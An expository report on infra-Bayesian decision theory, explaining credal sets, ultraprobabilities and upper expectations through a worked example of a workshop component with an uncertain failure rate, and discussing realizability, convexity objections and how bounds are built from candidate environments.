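# Ultraprobabilities: bounding an agent's performance over a set of candidate environments

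## Acting in an environment one can only partly describe

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when it can describe its environment only in part. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020 with a forum post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An ordinary probabilistic belief gives each event a single probability, but a belief in this theory can be a set of probability distributions. In the simplest case, the ultraprobability of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. An agent can use ultraprobabilities to bound its expected losses without claiming knowledge it lacks. The theory responds to a weakness in the Bayesian account of learning.

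### Environments, policies and losses

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research that studies agents learning by trial and error, models an agent's interaction with the world as a series of turns. On each turn the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation for every history and every next action. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each history, possibly at random.

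For example, a workshop has a component that may fail on any given day. Each morning the agent chooses between act A, which relies on the component for the day's work, and act B, which pays for a backup. The component runs either way, and in the evening the agent sees whether it failed. One possible environment is "the component fails with probability 0.2 every day, whatever happened before". In another, the failure probability starts at 0.2 and rises slightly with each day of wear, since an environment may depend on the whole history. One possible policy is "choose A until the first failure, then B every day after that".

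A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together fix the probability of every history, by multiplication along the turns:

$$\mu^\pi(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\;\mu(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t),$$

where $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the action and observation of turn $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before it. With the policy just described and a constant failure probability of 0.2, the chance of a good first day and a failure on the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

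A loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad an outcome is. Act A has a loss of 1 on a day when the component fails and 0 on any other day. Act B has a loss of 0.5 every day because of the backup. The total loss over many days is a weighted average of the daily losses, usually with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, which give later days less weight and keep the total between 0 and 1. The expected loss of a policy in an environment is the average of the total loss over all histories, each weighted by its probability. An agent that knew its environment would pick the policy with the smallest expected loss. If the component fails with probability 0.2, that policy is "always A", which has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for "always B".

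### The Bayesian method and the assumption under it

Agents rarely know their environment. A Bayesian agent handles this with a list of hypotheses, each describing an environment exactly, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. Each observation then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that made it more likely. Suppose the agent starts with two equally probable hypotheses, that the component fails with probability 0.2 each day and that it fails with probability 0.6. It forecasts a failure probability of 0.4 for the first day, so A looks better than B. If the component fails that day, Bayes' rule moves the weights to 0.25 and 0.75, and the forecast rises to 0.5, where A and B tie. A second failure raises the forecast to 0.56, and the agent switches to B.

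A Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the smallest expected loss, averaged over all its hypotheses and weighted by its prior. The weighted mixture of hypotheses is itself an environment, because it assigns a definite probability to every observation after every history. The agent therefore always has a single, complete probabilistic description of what will happen, however unsure it is.

The strongest guarantees for this method depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is exactly one of the agent's hypotheses. Game theorists say that a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth a positive probability, however small. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 result that, given a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This holds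 even if the future does not resemble the past. But it covers only what happens under the policy the agent actually follows, so an agent that never tries an action can stay wrong about it forever.

### Why the truth is usually missing from the list

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an agent cannot hold a complete description of the real world, because the agent is part of that world and smaller than it. The agent has no room for an accurate, detailed model, so it may be unable to hold even one correct hypothesis, let alone a long list of candidates to narrow down by observation.

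Diffractor and Vanessa contrast their approach with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, whose prior covers every computable environment. No computer can run AIXI, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places it at a harder level of incomputability than the environments among its hypotheses. Those hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains AIXI. Diffractor and Vanessa make a more general point about learning algorithms, which is that an algorithm cannot use a perfect description of its environment if the environment takes more computation than the algorithm has.

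More computing power would not obviously let an agent describe its environment fully. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, model the agent as an automaton running inside a finite region of a larger computation, much as a pattern of cells can run inside Conway's Game of Life. The environment then has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. They study agents that never stop learning, which is a different response to the same problem.

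Self-reference is a separate obstacle. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that an agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite, so no agent has a perfect model of itself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls realizability implausible for open-ended deployment because the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

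The first of two decent replies is that a true theory can be short. An agent might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of its universe, and these could take up little memory. Demski and Garrabrant grant this, but a Bayesian hypothesis has to give the probabilities of observations, and a small agent cannot work those out from the physics.

The other reply is to construct agents that belong to the universe they reason about and still have a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents, with a prior that covers all computable universes. They rely on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines that consult the same device, and that answer at random where any definite answer would produce a contradiction. Being part of the world therefore does not by itself make realizability inconsistent. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, models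 of this kind need unlimited processing power, so the case against realizability still holds for any agent that one could build.

### What a Bayesian agent keeps, and what it loses

Bayesian updating does not become worthless when the truth is missing. Let $w(h)$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $h$, and let $h(e)$ be the probability that $h$ gives to a sequence of observations $e$. The agent's own probability for $e$ is the mixture $m(e)=\sum_h w(h)\,h(e)$, which is at least as large as any single term $w(h)\,h(e)$. Taking negative logarithms gives

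$$-\log m(e)\;\le\;-\log h(e)+\log\frac{1}{w(h)}.$$

A standard penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened (this is not the loss defined above). The inequality holds for every hypothesis on the list and every sequence, whatever the true environment is. If an agent gave $h$ a prior weight of one in a thousand, its total penalty exceeds that of $h$ by at most log 1000, about 6.9, however long the sequence is.

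The comparison covers only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose the earlier agent, with the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.6, faces a component that follows neither. The component fails on day 1, works for 4 days, fails for 16, works for 64, fails for 256, and so on. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by three, and each good day halves them. After the 16 failures the odds are about 8 million to one for 0.6. After the 64 good days they are about 2.3 trillion to one for 0.2. The agent then enters a stretch of 256 failures almost certain that failures are rare, and if it picks the act that looks better each morning, it will stay with A through the first 27 of them. Later swings in the odds are even larger. The agent's forecasting penalty never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than log 2, but this bound guarantees little when both hypotheses predict badly.

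Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among the things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's probabilities may also be badly calibrated, its estimates of an average can be off by any amount, and it may misidentify causes. More importantly for decisions, they add that the bounded penalty covers AIXI's predictions, but the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

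Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian reasoning comes with no guarantees when the prior is misspecified. Taken literally, this overlooks the guarantee given by the inequality above, but she is right that convergence to the truth is not guaranteed. She allowed an exception for ergodic environments, which are roughly those that settle into a stable statistical pattern. The component with ever longer stretches never settles, and she considers ergodicity too strong an assumption for realistic cases.

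### Describing only what one knows

An agent that cannot describe its whole environment may still know something about it. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits, where the agent's hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. The hypothesis doesn't cover the remaining bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. A Bayesian agent cannot leave those bits unspecified, because any prior over the ways of filling the gaps gives every bit a definite probability. If the agent treats the unknown bits as fair coin flips, for instance, it becomes certain, without evidence, that half of them will be 1 in the long run. Every hypothesis that a Bayesian agent can work with is computationally simple, so the agent also assigns probability 1 to the world being simple, which Kosoy called a "dogmatic belief".

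An agent faces Knightian uncertainty when it has no grounds for assigning probabilities. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this uncertainty from measurable risk in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). An agent can represent it by keeping every probability distribution that fits what it knows, without weighting them. Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed and convex. Aryal and colleagues trace the idea to Isaac Levi's 1980 work on sets of probability functions as states of belief and to Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probabilities.

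"Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of any two distributions in it, such as the mixture produced by flipping a coin to choose which of the two generates the outcome. Convexity is natural because an agent with no grounds to exclude either distribution has no grounds to exclude the coin flip. When there are only two outcomes, a single number, the probability of one of them, describes a distribution, so a credal set is an interval. For the bit sequence, the credal set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to a 0 in every second place, with no restriction on the other places.

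A credal set therefore works as a partial description of the environment. It must contain the true environment, but the agent need not be able to specify that environment exactly. This requirement is much weaker than realizability, but a set drawn too narrowly can still exclude the truth, just as a bad prior can.

### The component with an unknown failure rate

Now reduce the workshop to a single day and a single decision. The component fails with probability $q$, and the agent knows only that $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Its credal set is that interval. The losses are as before:

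| | Component fails | Component works | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | 0 | $q$ |
| Act B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian agent needs a prior over $q$, and the obvious candidate is the uniform prior between 0.2 and 0.6. The average of $q$ is then 0.4. Act A has an expected loss of 0.4 and act B has 0.5, so the agent chooses A.

The figure of 0.4 depends a good deal on the prior. An agent could just as well put a uniform prior on the component's average life, which is $1/q$ days and so lies between 1⅔ and 5. Its expected loss from A would then be about 0.33. A more pessimistic agent that puts four fifths of its weight on 0.6 and the rest on 0.2 gets an expected loss of 0.52 from A and chooses B. All three priors are consistent with everything the agent knows, and nothing in its evidence favours one of them. What can the agent be sure of about its expected loss under each act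 if it uses only the interval and no prior?

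## What an ultraprobability is

The agent can be sure that its expected loss is between 0.2 and 0.6 under act A and exactly 0.5 under act B. An agent that wants to bound its losses compares the upper bounds, 0.6 and 0.5, and prefers B. This upper bound is called the upper expectation of the loss. An ultraprobability is the corresponding upper bound on the probability of an event.

### Upper and lower expectation

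Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, and let $f$ be a quantity that depends on the outcome, such as a loss. Each distribution $p$ in a credal set $C$ gives $f$ an expected value $E_p[f]=\sum_x p(x)f(x)$. The upper expectation of $f$ is the largest of these values, and the lower expectation is the smallest:

$$\overline{E}_C[f]=\max_{p\in C}E_p[f],\qquad \underline{E}_C[f]=\min_{p\in C}E_p[f].$$

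*Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) uses these definitions to study random processes with partly unknown probabilities. A largest value always exists because a credal set includes its boundary. If $q$ could take any value up to but not including 0.6, the expected loss of A could get arbitrarily close to 0.6, but no distribution in the set would give exactly 0.6.

An ultradistribution is a belief that an agent evaluates by its upper expectation. In the simplest case it is a credal set. To get the ultraprobability of an event $E$, take the quantity $1_E$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of $1_E$ under a distribution is the probability of $E$, so its upper expectation is

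$$\overline{P}_C(E)=\overline{E}_C[1_E]=\max_{p\in C}p(E).$$

The component's failure has an ultraprobability of 0.6. Its survival has probability $1-q$, which is largest when $q$ is 0.2, so survival has an ultraprobability of 0.8.

In this report, an ultraprobability is the number that an ultradistribution gives to an event. Published work on infra-Bayesianism defines "ultradistributions" and "ultracontributions" but does not appear to use "ultraprobability". When the belief is a credal set, the established term for this number is "upper probability".

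A credal set need not be an interval. Suppose an agent knows only that no face of a die has a probability above 1/3. The ultraprobability of a six is then 1/3. The ultraprobability of an even number is 1, because the set includes a die that lands on 2, 4 and 6 with probability 1/3 each. If the agent's loss is the number rolled divided by 6, the worst distribution gives 4, 5 and 6 probability 1/3 each. The upper expected loss is therefore 5/6, compared with 7/12 for a fair die.

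Learning theorists call distributions with a cap of this kind "smooth". *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that the smooth distributions form a credal set, so an opponent who must pick a smooth distribution is a special case of one who picks from a credal set. Škulj notes that linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method, can compute the lower expectation for larger problems. The same method gives the upper expectation.

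### Why the two numbers can add up to 1.4

Exactly one of failure and survival must happen, so their probabilities sum to 1 under every distribution in the set. Their ultraprobabilities sum to 1.4 because each is a maximum, and the two maxima come from different distributions. Failure has its highest probability, 0.6, under the distribution with $q=0.6$, where survival has probability 0.4. Survival has its highest probability, 0.8, under the distribution with $q=0.2$, where failure has probability 0.2.

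The excess over 1 measures the agent's uncertainty about $q$. Survival is most probable when failure is least probable, so the ultraprobability of survival is 1 minus the lower probability of failure. The excess is therefore the gap between the upper and lower probabilities of failure, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is zero when the agent knows $q$ exactly.

A well-known argument holds that probabilities must add up to 1, because otherwise an opponent can offer the agent a package of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose one ticket pays 100 if a component fails and another pays 100 if it works. An agent that bought them for 60 and 80 would spend 140 to receive 100. But a cautious buyer would not pay those prices, because the buyer gains when the event happens, so the bad case is that the event is improbable.

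*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) works through bets of this kind for an agent that maximises its lowest expected reward. The event's lower probability sets the most the agent will pay for a bet on it, so it pays at most 20 for the component's failure ticket and at most 40 for the survival ticket. When the agent sells tickets, a payout is a loss, so the ultraprobabilities set its minimum prices, which are 60 for the failure ticket and 80 for the survival ticket. An opponent who sells the agent both tickets receives at most 60 and has to pay out 100, and one who buys both pays at least 140 to receive 100.

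No package of trades at these prices can guarantee the agent a loss. Each trade has an expected gain of at least zero under every distribution in the credal set, so the whole package does too, whereas a guaranteed loss would have a negative expected gain. But the agent turns down some trades that a Bayesian would accept, since it will neither buy nor sell the failure ticket at a price between 20 and 60.

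### The properties of the upper expectation

Write $U(f)$ for the upper expectation of $f$ over some fixed credal set. It has four basic properties:

- It is monotone: if $f\le g$ in every outcome, then $U(f)\le U(g)$.
- It is subadditive: $U(f+g)\le U(f)+U(g)$.
- It is positively homogeneous: $U(\lambda f)=\lambda U(f)$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$.
- It is exact on constants: $U(c)=c$ for every fixed number $c$.

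The expected value under a single distribution has all of these properties, and the second holds with equality. Taking the maximum over a set of distributions preserves the other three but turns the equality for sums into an inequality. The distribution that is worst for $f$ may not be the worst for $g$, so the worst case for $f + g$ can be less than the sum of the two separate worst cases.

This matters for decisions because hedging can reduce the upper expected loss. Suppose an act A′ reverses A's losses, with a loss of 1 when the component works and 0 when it fails. The upper expected loss is 0.8 for A′ and 0.6 for A. An agent that puts half its stake on each has a loss of 0.5 in both outcomes, so its upper expected loss is 0.5, below the average of 0.7. A Bayesian agent gets no such benefit, because its expected loss from the hedge is the average of its expected losses from A and A′.

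It also follows that adding a fixed fee $c$ to $f$ raises the upper expectation by exactly $c$. Subadditivity gives $U(f+c)\le U(f)+c$. Applying it again to $f+c$ and $-c$ gives $U(f)\le U(f+c)-c$, so $U(f+c)=U(f)+c$. Charging the same fee for every act therefore never changes which act the agent prefers.

Homogeneity does not extend to negative multipliers. The largest value of $E_p[-f]$ is minus the smallest value of $E_p[f]$, so reversing the sign of $f$ turns an upper expectation into a lower one. *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (2012) defines the upper quantity by this relation, $U(f)=-\underline{E}_C[-f]$. An agent that can compute upper expectations for all quantities can therefore compute lower ones, and vice versa.

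### Recovering the set from the numbers

With two outcomes, the ultraprobabilities of events are enough to recover the credal set. An ultraprobability of 0.6 for failure means $q$ is at most 0.6, and an ultraprobability of 0.8 for survival means $q$ is at least 0.2. Together, these bounds give the original interval. With three outcomes, the ultraprobabilities of events may not be enough. Suppose the component can run normally, run slowly, or fail, with losses of 0, 0.5, and 1 respectively. One agent knows only that failure is no more probable than normal running. Another knows only that the probability of failure is at most 0.5.

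Both agents assign an ultraprobability of 0.5 to failure and 1 to every other possible event. But the second agent's set contains a distribution in which the component fails half the time and runs slowly the other half, so its upper expected loss is 0.75. For the first agent, any probability of failure comes with at least as much probability of normal running, so the average loss over those two outcomes is at most 0.5, and its upper expected loss is 0.5. An agent that recorded only its ultraprobabilities could not distinguish these two cases.

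The upper expectations of all quantities, and not just of events, do determine the credal set. Let $U$ be any rule that gives a number to each quantity on a finite set of outcomes and has the four properties above. Then exactly one credal set has $U$ as its upper expectation, namely

$$C=\{p:\;E_p[f]\le U(f)\ \text{for every } f\}.$$

The equivalent result for lower expectations is the lower envelope theorem. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) describes it as a one-to-one correspondence and derives the finite case from the separation of convex sets by hyperplanes, which are flat planes generalized to any number of dimensions. In geometry, $U$ is the "support function" of the set, which records how far the set extends in each direction. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) uses the same term for the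 lower expectation.

The proof uses a geometrical fact: if $K$ is a closed, bounded, convex set and $y$ is a point outside it, some hyperplane has $K$ on one side and $y$ on the other. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (2016) gives an elementary proof. Take the point $x_0$ of $K$ closest to $y$, and let $k=y-x_0$. If some other point $x$ of $K$ lay further than $x_0$ in the direction of $k$, moving a little way from $x_0$ towards $x$ would bring us closer to $y$. Convexity keeps that path inside $K$, so $x_0$ would not have been the closest point. Hence $k\cdot x\le k\cdot x_0<k\cdot y$ for every $x$ in $K$, and the hyperplane perpendicular to $k$, halfway between $x_0$ and $y$, separates $K$ from $y$.

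We can apply this to beliefs by treating a distribution as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. The arrow $k$ then assigns a number to each outcome, as a loss does, and $k\cdot p$ is the expected value of that quantity under $p$. The geometrical fact therefore means that, for any distribution outside a credal set, some quantity's expected value under that distribution is higher than its upper expectation over the set.

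Two different credal sets therefore differ in the upper expectation of at least one quantity. One set contains a distribution that the other lacks, and the separating quantity has a higher upper expectation over the first set. In the example with the slow component, the loss, with values 0, 0.5 and 1, is such a quantity.

We still need to show that the set $C$ defined above reproduces $U$. By definition, no member of $C$ gives any $g$ an expected value above $U(g)$, so it is enough to find, for each $g$, a member that reaches $U(g)$. Subtracting a constant from $g$ shifts its expected value and $U(g)$ equally, so we can assume that $U(g)=0$.

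1. Let $A$ be the collection of all quantities $f$ with $U(f)\le 0$. Subadditivity and homogeneity make $A$ convex. The quantity $g$ lies on its edge, because adding any positive constant to $g$ takes it out of $A$.
2. A version of the separation fact for points on the edge of a closed convex set gives weights $w$, not all zero, such that $w\cdot f\le w\cdot g$ for every $f$ in $A$. Both 0 and $2g$ belong to $A$, which forces $w\cdot g=0$.
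3. If $f$ is never negative, then $-f$ belongs to $A$ by monotonicity, so $w\cdot f\ge 0$. The weights are therefore never negative, and dividing them by their total gives a probability distribution $p$.
4. For any $f$, the quantity $f-U(f)$ belongs to $A$, so $E_p[f]\le U(f)$. This puts $p$ in $C$, and $E_p[g]=0=U(g)$ as required.

An agent can therefore state its belief as a set of distributions or as a rule for upper expectations, and converting between the two loses no information. The case of infinitely many outcomes requires more care about continuity and a more general separation result, the Hahn–Banach theorem.

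The correspondence also shows why requiring the set to be convex does no harm. Suppose the agent knows that the component came from one of two batches, with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. The set of these two distributions has the same upper expectations as the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.6, because a mixture of two distributions never has a higher expected value than both of them. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a post on agents whose environment can predict them, states the general result that adding a set's mixtures and boundary to it leaves its upper expected loss unchanged.

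### Losses, rewards and the word "optimistic"

Many authors work with utilities or rewards, where high is good. A loss $L$ between 0 and 1 becomes a utility if one subtracts it from 1. Under any probability distribution the expected utility is then 1 minus the expected loss, so the distribution with the largest expected loss is also the one with the smallest expected utility:

$$\underline{E}_C[1-L]=1-\overline{E}_C[L].$$

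Act A has an upper expected loss of 0.6 and a lower expected utility of 0.4. For act B both figures are 0.5. An agent that minimises its upper expected loss always chooses the same act as one that maximises its lower expected utility.

An infradistribution is a belief that the agent evaluates by its lower expectation. For credal sets, an infradistribution applied to utilities and an ultradistribution applied to losses express the same belief in different notation. Aryal and colleagues plan with lower expectations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical universe, Kosoy and Appel use losses and upper expectations, which they call "a purely notational choice". They support this by noting that Appel first wrote most of the proofs with infradistributions and found them fairly easy to convert.

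The word "optimistic" is confusing when ultradistributions are applied to losses. Kosoy and Appel introduced ultradistributions, with no particular use in mind, as the optimistic counterpart of infradistributions, for an agent that counts on the best distribution in its set. They were taking expectations of utilities, and the largest expected utility is the most optimistic figure, whereas the largest expected loss is the most pessimistic. The table gives the figures for act A.

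| | Utility of act A | Loss of act A |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation | 0.4 (cautious) | 0.2 (optimistic) |
| Upper expectation | 0.8 (optimistic) | 0.6 (cautious) |

An agent using the optimistic figures would choose A, because its loss of 0.2 is lower than B's 0.5, while an agent using the cautious figures would choose B. The prefix "ultra" means only that one takes the maximum, and whether this is cautious depends on what the numbers measure.

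The same applies to events. The ultraprobability of failure, 0.6, is a cautious figure because the agent wants to avoid failure. The ultraprobability of survival, 0.8, is optimistic because it corresponds to the lowest failure rate in the agent's set. A cautious agent should estimate its chance of survival using the lower probability, 0.4.

### How it differs from related ideas

A second-order probability is a probability distribution over $q$, such as the Bayesian agent's uniform prior. Averaging over it gives a single probability for failure and another for survival, and the two add up to 1. A credal set has no weights, so it can't be averaged this way. An ultraprobability of 0.6 means that the agent has no grounds to rule out a failure rate of 0.6, not that it thinks the rate is probably near 0.6.

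Some formalisms lie in between. *Decision analysis with indeterminate or incoherent probabilities* (Nau, 1989) attaches confidence weights to a person's upper and lower probabilities, so that their belief in an event becomes a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Such a curve can represent the view that 0.4 is a more credible failure rate than 0.6, which a plain credal set cannot do because each distribution is either in it or out of it.

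A confidence interval can look like a credal set, but it has a coverage percentage, which a credal set lacks. Suppose the component fails with the same probability $q$ every day, independently of other days, and the agent has seen 30 failures in 100 days. A standard 95% confidence interval for $q$ runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. The 95% means that if one repeated the 100 days many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The agent could use this interval as its credal set, and A would then have an upper expected loss of 0.39. But this bound would hold only if the interval contained the true rate, and about one in twenty such intervals does not.

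Walley's upper prevision is much closer. In his theory, a person's lower prevision of an uncertain payment is the highest price they would pay for it, and their upper prevision is the lowest price they would sell it for. If the two prices are equal, that price is fair in the sense of Bruno de Finetti, who based ordinary probability on betting, as *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains. Walley calls prices coherent if they fit together properly. An upper prevision defined for all quantities on a finite set of outcomes is coherent exactly when it has the four properties above, so by the correspondence, a coherent upper prevision of this kind is the upper expectation over a credal set.

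In the simplest case, an ultraprobability is an old idea under a new name. Kosoy and Appel came up with it independently and only later learned of the literature on imprecise probability. The main difference is that Walley starts from what a person is willing to buy and sell, while an infra-Bayesian agent starts from a partial description of its environment.

### The general case and its changing names

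Infra-Bayesianism also allows beliefs that are not credal sets. According to the theory's entry on nLab, a wiki for mathematics and philosophy, infradistributions generalise credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. Kosoy and Appel originally called the credal-set case a "crisp infradistribution".

In the general form that Aryal and colleagues describe, each member of a belief combines a probabilistic part with an offset, a fixed amount added to the expected value. The older paper *Convex Imprecise Previsions* studies related lower previsions, found by adding a separate constant to each distribution's expected value and then taking the minimum over a set of distributions. These lower previsions need not be homogeneous, because doubling a payment does not double the constants.

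In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the corresponding object for losses is a homogeneous ultradistribution. This is a set of contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total mass may be below 1. At least one member must have a total mass of exactly 1, and the set must contain every contribution that lies below one of its members. Adding all the contributions that lie below the members of a credal set turns it into a homogeneous ultradistribution. This doesn't change any ultraprobability or upper expected loss, because removing mass can't raise the expected value of a nonnegative quantity.

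The mirror relation with utilities needs an adjustment when a contribution's total mass is less than 1. The missing mass adds no loss, so it must count as a utility of 1, the best possible result. The mirror image of a contribution with total mass 0.9 is therefore the same measure with a fixed 0.1 added to its expected utility. This is the offset in the infradistribution version.

The names have continued to change. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses "supracontribution" for what earlier work called an ultracontribution. The symbol □X means the homogeneous ultradistributions on a set X in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* but the credal sets on X in the later post. Diffractor and Vanessa no longer recommend their original sequence as an introduction and warn that its notation is obsolete.

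## Building one from a family of candidate environments

The credal sets so far describe a single uncertain outcome, such as whether the component fails today. An agent that acts over many days needs distributions over whole histories, which depend partly on its own actions. It can build these distributions from a list of candidate environments, meaning those that fit what it knows.

### From a list of candidates to a bound

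Suppose the workshop runs for two days, the total loss is the average of the two daily losses, and the agent has three candidates. Under $\mu_1$ the component fails with probability 0.2 each day, and under $\mu_2$ it fails with probability 0.6. Under $\mu_3$ it wears out, so its failure probability is 0.2 on the first day and 0.6 on the second. The construction goes as follows:

1. List the candidates. Here the list is $\mathcal E=\{\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_3\}$.
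2. Fix a policy $\pi$. Let it be "choose A on day 1, then A again if the component worked and B if it failed".
3. For each candidate $\mu$, multiply along the turns to get the distribution $\mu^\pi$ over histories.
4. Add every mixture of these distributions and every limit of such mixtures. This gives the credal set $C_\pi=\mathrm{cl}\,\mathrm{conv}\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in\mathcal E\}$, where "conv" adds the mixtures and "cl" adds the limits.
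5. Take the upper expectation of the loss over $C_\pi$.

| History | Loss | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\mu_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fails, then B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A works, then A fails | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| A works, then A works | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| **Expected loss** | | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The upper expected loss of this policy is 0.57, attained under candidate $\mu_2$. The same steps give 0.6 for "always A" and 0.5 for "always B".

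Different policies lead to different histories, so the agent's full belief is a rule that assigns a credal set to each policy. Infra-Bayesians call this rule a causal law, or a belief function in their older posts.

The agent can mix the candidates before or after fixing the policy and get the same result. A weighted mixture of environments is itself an environment, and under every policy it produces the same weighted mixture of history distributions. For example, the equal mixture of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ gives the same forecasts as the earlier Bayesian agent with those two hypotheses. Those forecasts change after every observation, so the mixture differs from the environment "the component fails with probability 0.4 every day".

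### Why closing the set leaves the bound alone

Step 4 usually adds infinitely many distributions, but it doesn't raise the upper expected loss. Let $M$ be the largest expected value that any candidate gives to a quantity $f$. A mixture never has a higher expected value than all of the distributions it mixes, so no mixture gives $f$ an expected value above $M$. If a sequence of mixtures approaches some distribution $p$, then with finitely many histories, the expected values of $f$ under those mixtures approach its expected value under $p$. None of them exceeds $M$, so their limit doesn't either. The original distributions are still in the set, so the upper expectation is exactly $M$. Since $f$ could be any quantity, including the indicator of an event, step 4 doesn't change any ultraprobability.

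If the list of candidates is infinite, there may be no largest value, and $M$ is then the smallest number that no candidate's value exceeds. Closing the set adds a distribution whose value is $M$.

When histories are infinite, closing the set can raise an event's ultraprobability. Suppose that, for every $n$, the component first fails on day $n$ in candidate $n$. As $n$ grows, these candidates approach an environment in which the component never fails, so the closed set includes that environment. The event "the component never fails" has probability 0 under every candidate but an ultraprobability of 1 over the closed set.

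Discounted losses avoid this problem. With the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, two histories that agree for the first $n$ days have total losses that differ by at most $\gamma^n$. So if a sequence of distributions approaches $p$ on every finite stretch of days, the expected losses approach the expected loss under $p$. Infra-Bayesian theory generally requires losses to be continuous in this sense.

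### The objection that mixtures add what the evidence excludes

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy calls a set of distributions and its closed convex version "equivalent for all practical purposes". Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, argue that the difference can cost an agent money.

One of their examples is a factory-made die that favours either 1 at the expense of 2 or 2 at the expense of 1. The favoured face has probability 3/12, the other has 1/12, and the remaining four have 1/6 each. For a single throw, an equal mixture of the two possibilities gives the same probabilities as a fair die, even though the agent knows its die isn't fair.

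Mixtures can also destroy independence. Suppose an agent knows that two tosses of a coin are independent and that the probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of two heads is 0.01 at the low end of the range and 0.25 at the high end, so an equal mixture of the two gives 0.13. But the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.3 on each toss, so independence would require 0.09 for two heads.

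Kyburg and Pittarelli then let an opponent bet against an agent that sets its odds by this mixture. The agent pays $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and it sells for $25.50 a ticket that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair under the mixture. But if the coin's true probability of heads is $r$, the opponent's expected gain in dollars is

$$-250r^2+150r-12.5.$$

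This is zero at $r=0.1$ and $r=0.5$, positive everywhere in between, and reaches 10 at $r=0.3$. The package never gives the agent a positive expected gain, and it gives an expected loss for almost every coin the agent considers possible.

This is a problem for any rule that lets an agent adopt one member of its set and act on it. An agent that minimises its upper expected loss instead evaluates the whole package over the whole set. The package has an upper expected loss of $10, compared with 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. The mixture can't change this result because the package's expected loss under the mixture is zero.

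The objection also applies to Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which permits any act that has the best expected utility under at least one member of the set. Suppose the component's failure rate is either 0.2 or 0.6, and the agent can choose act A, the reversed act A′, or an act C with a fixed loss of 0.45:

| | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.6 | Mixture with rate 0.5 | Upper expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
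| Act A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Act A′ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Act C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

C is not the best act under either of the two possible rates, so Levi's rule excludes it when the set contains only those two. The rule permits C once the set includes their mixtures. Kyburg and Pittarelli give a similar case with three acts and call the result unnecessary indecisiveness. C has the lowest upper expected loss with or without the mixtures, so its selection by that criterion comes from judging acts by their worst case, not from convexity. Some readers will find the selection odd, since the agent knows that C isn't the best act.

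The mixtures are also less strange when they apply to whole histories. Over many throws, mixing the factory's two dice means that someone picks one of them at random and throws it every time. The probability that the first two throws are both 1 is then 5/144, compared with 4/144 for a fair die. Under every such mixture, the long-run frequency of 1s is either 1/12 or 3/12 with probability 1, so the set does not include a fair die thrown repeatedly.

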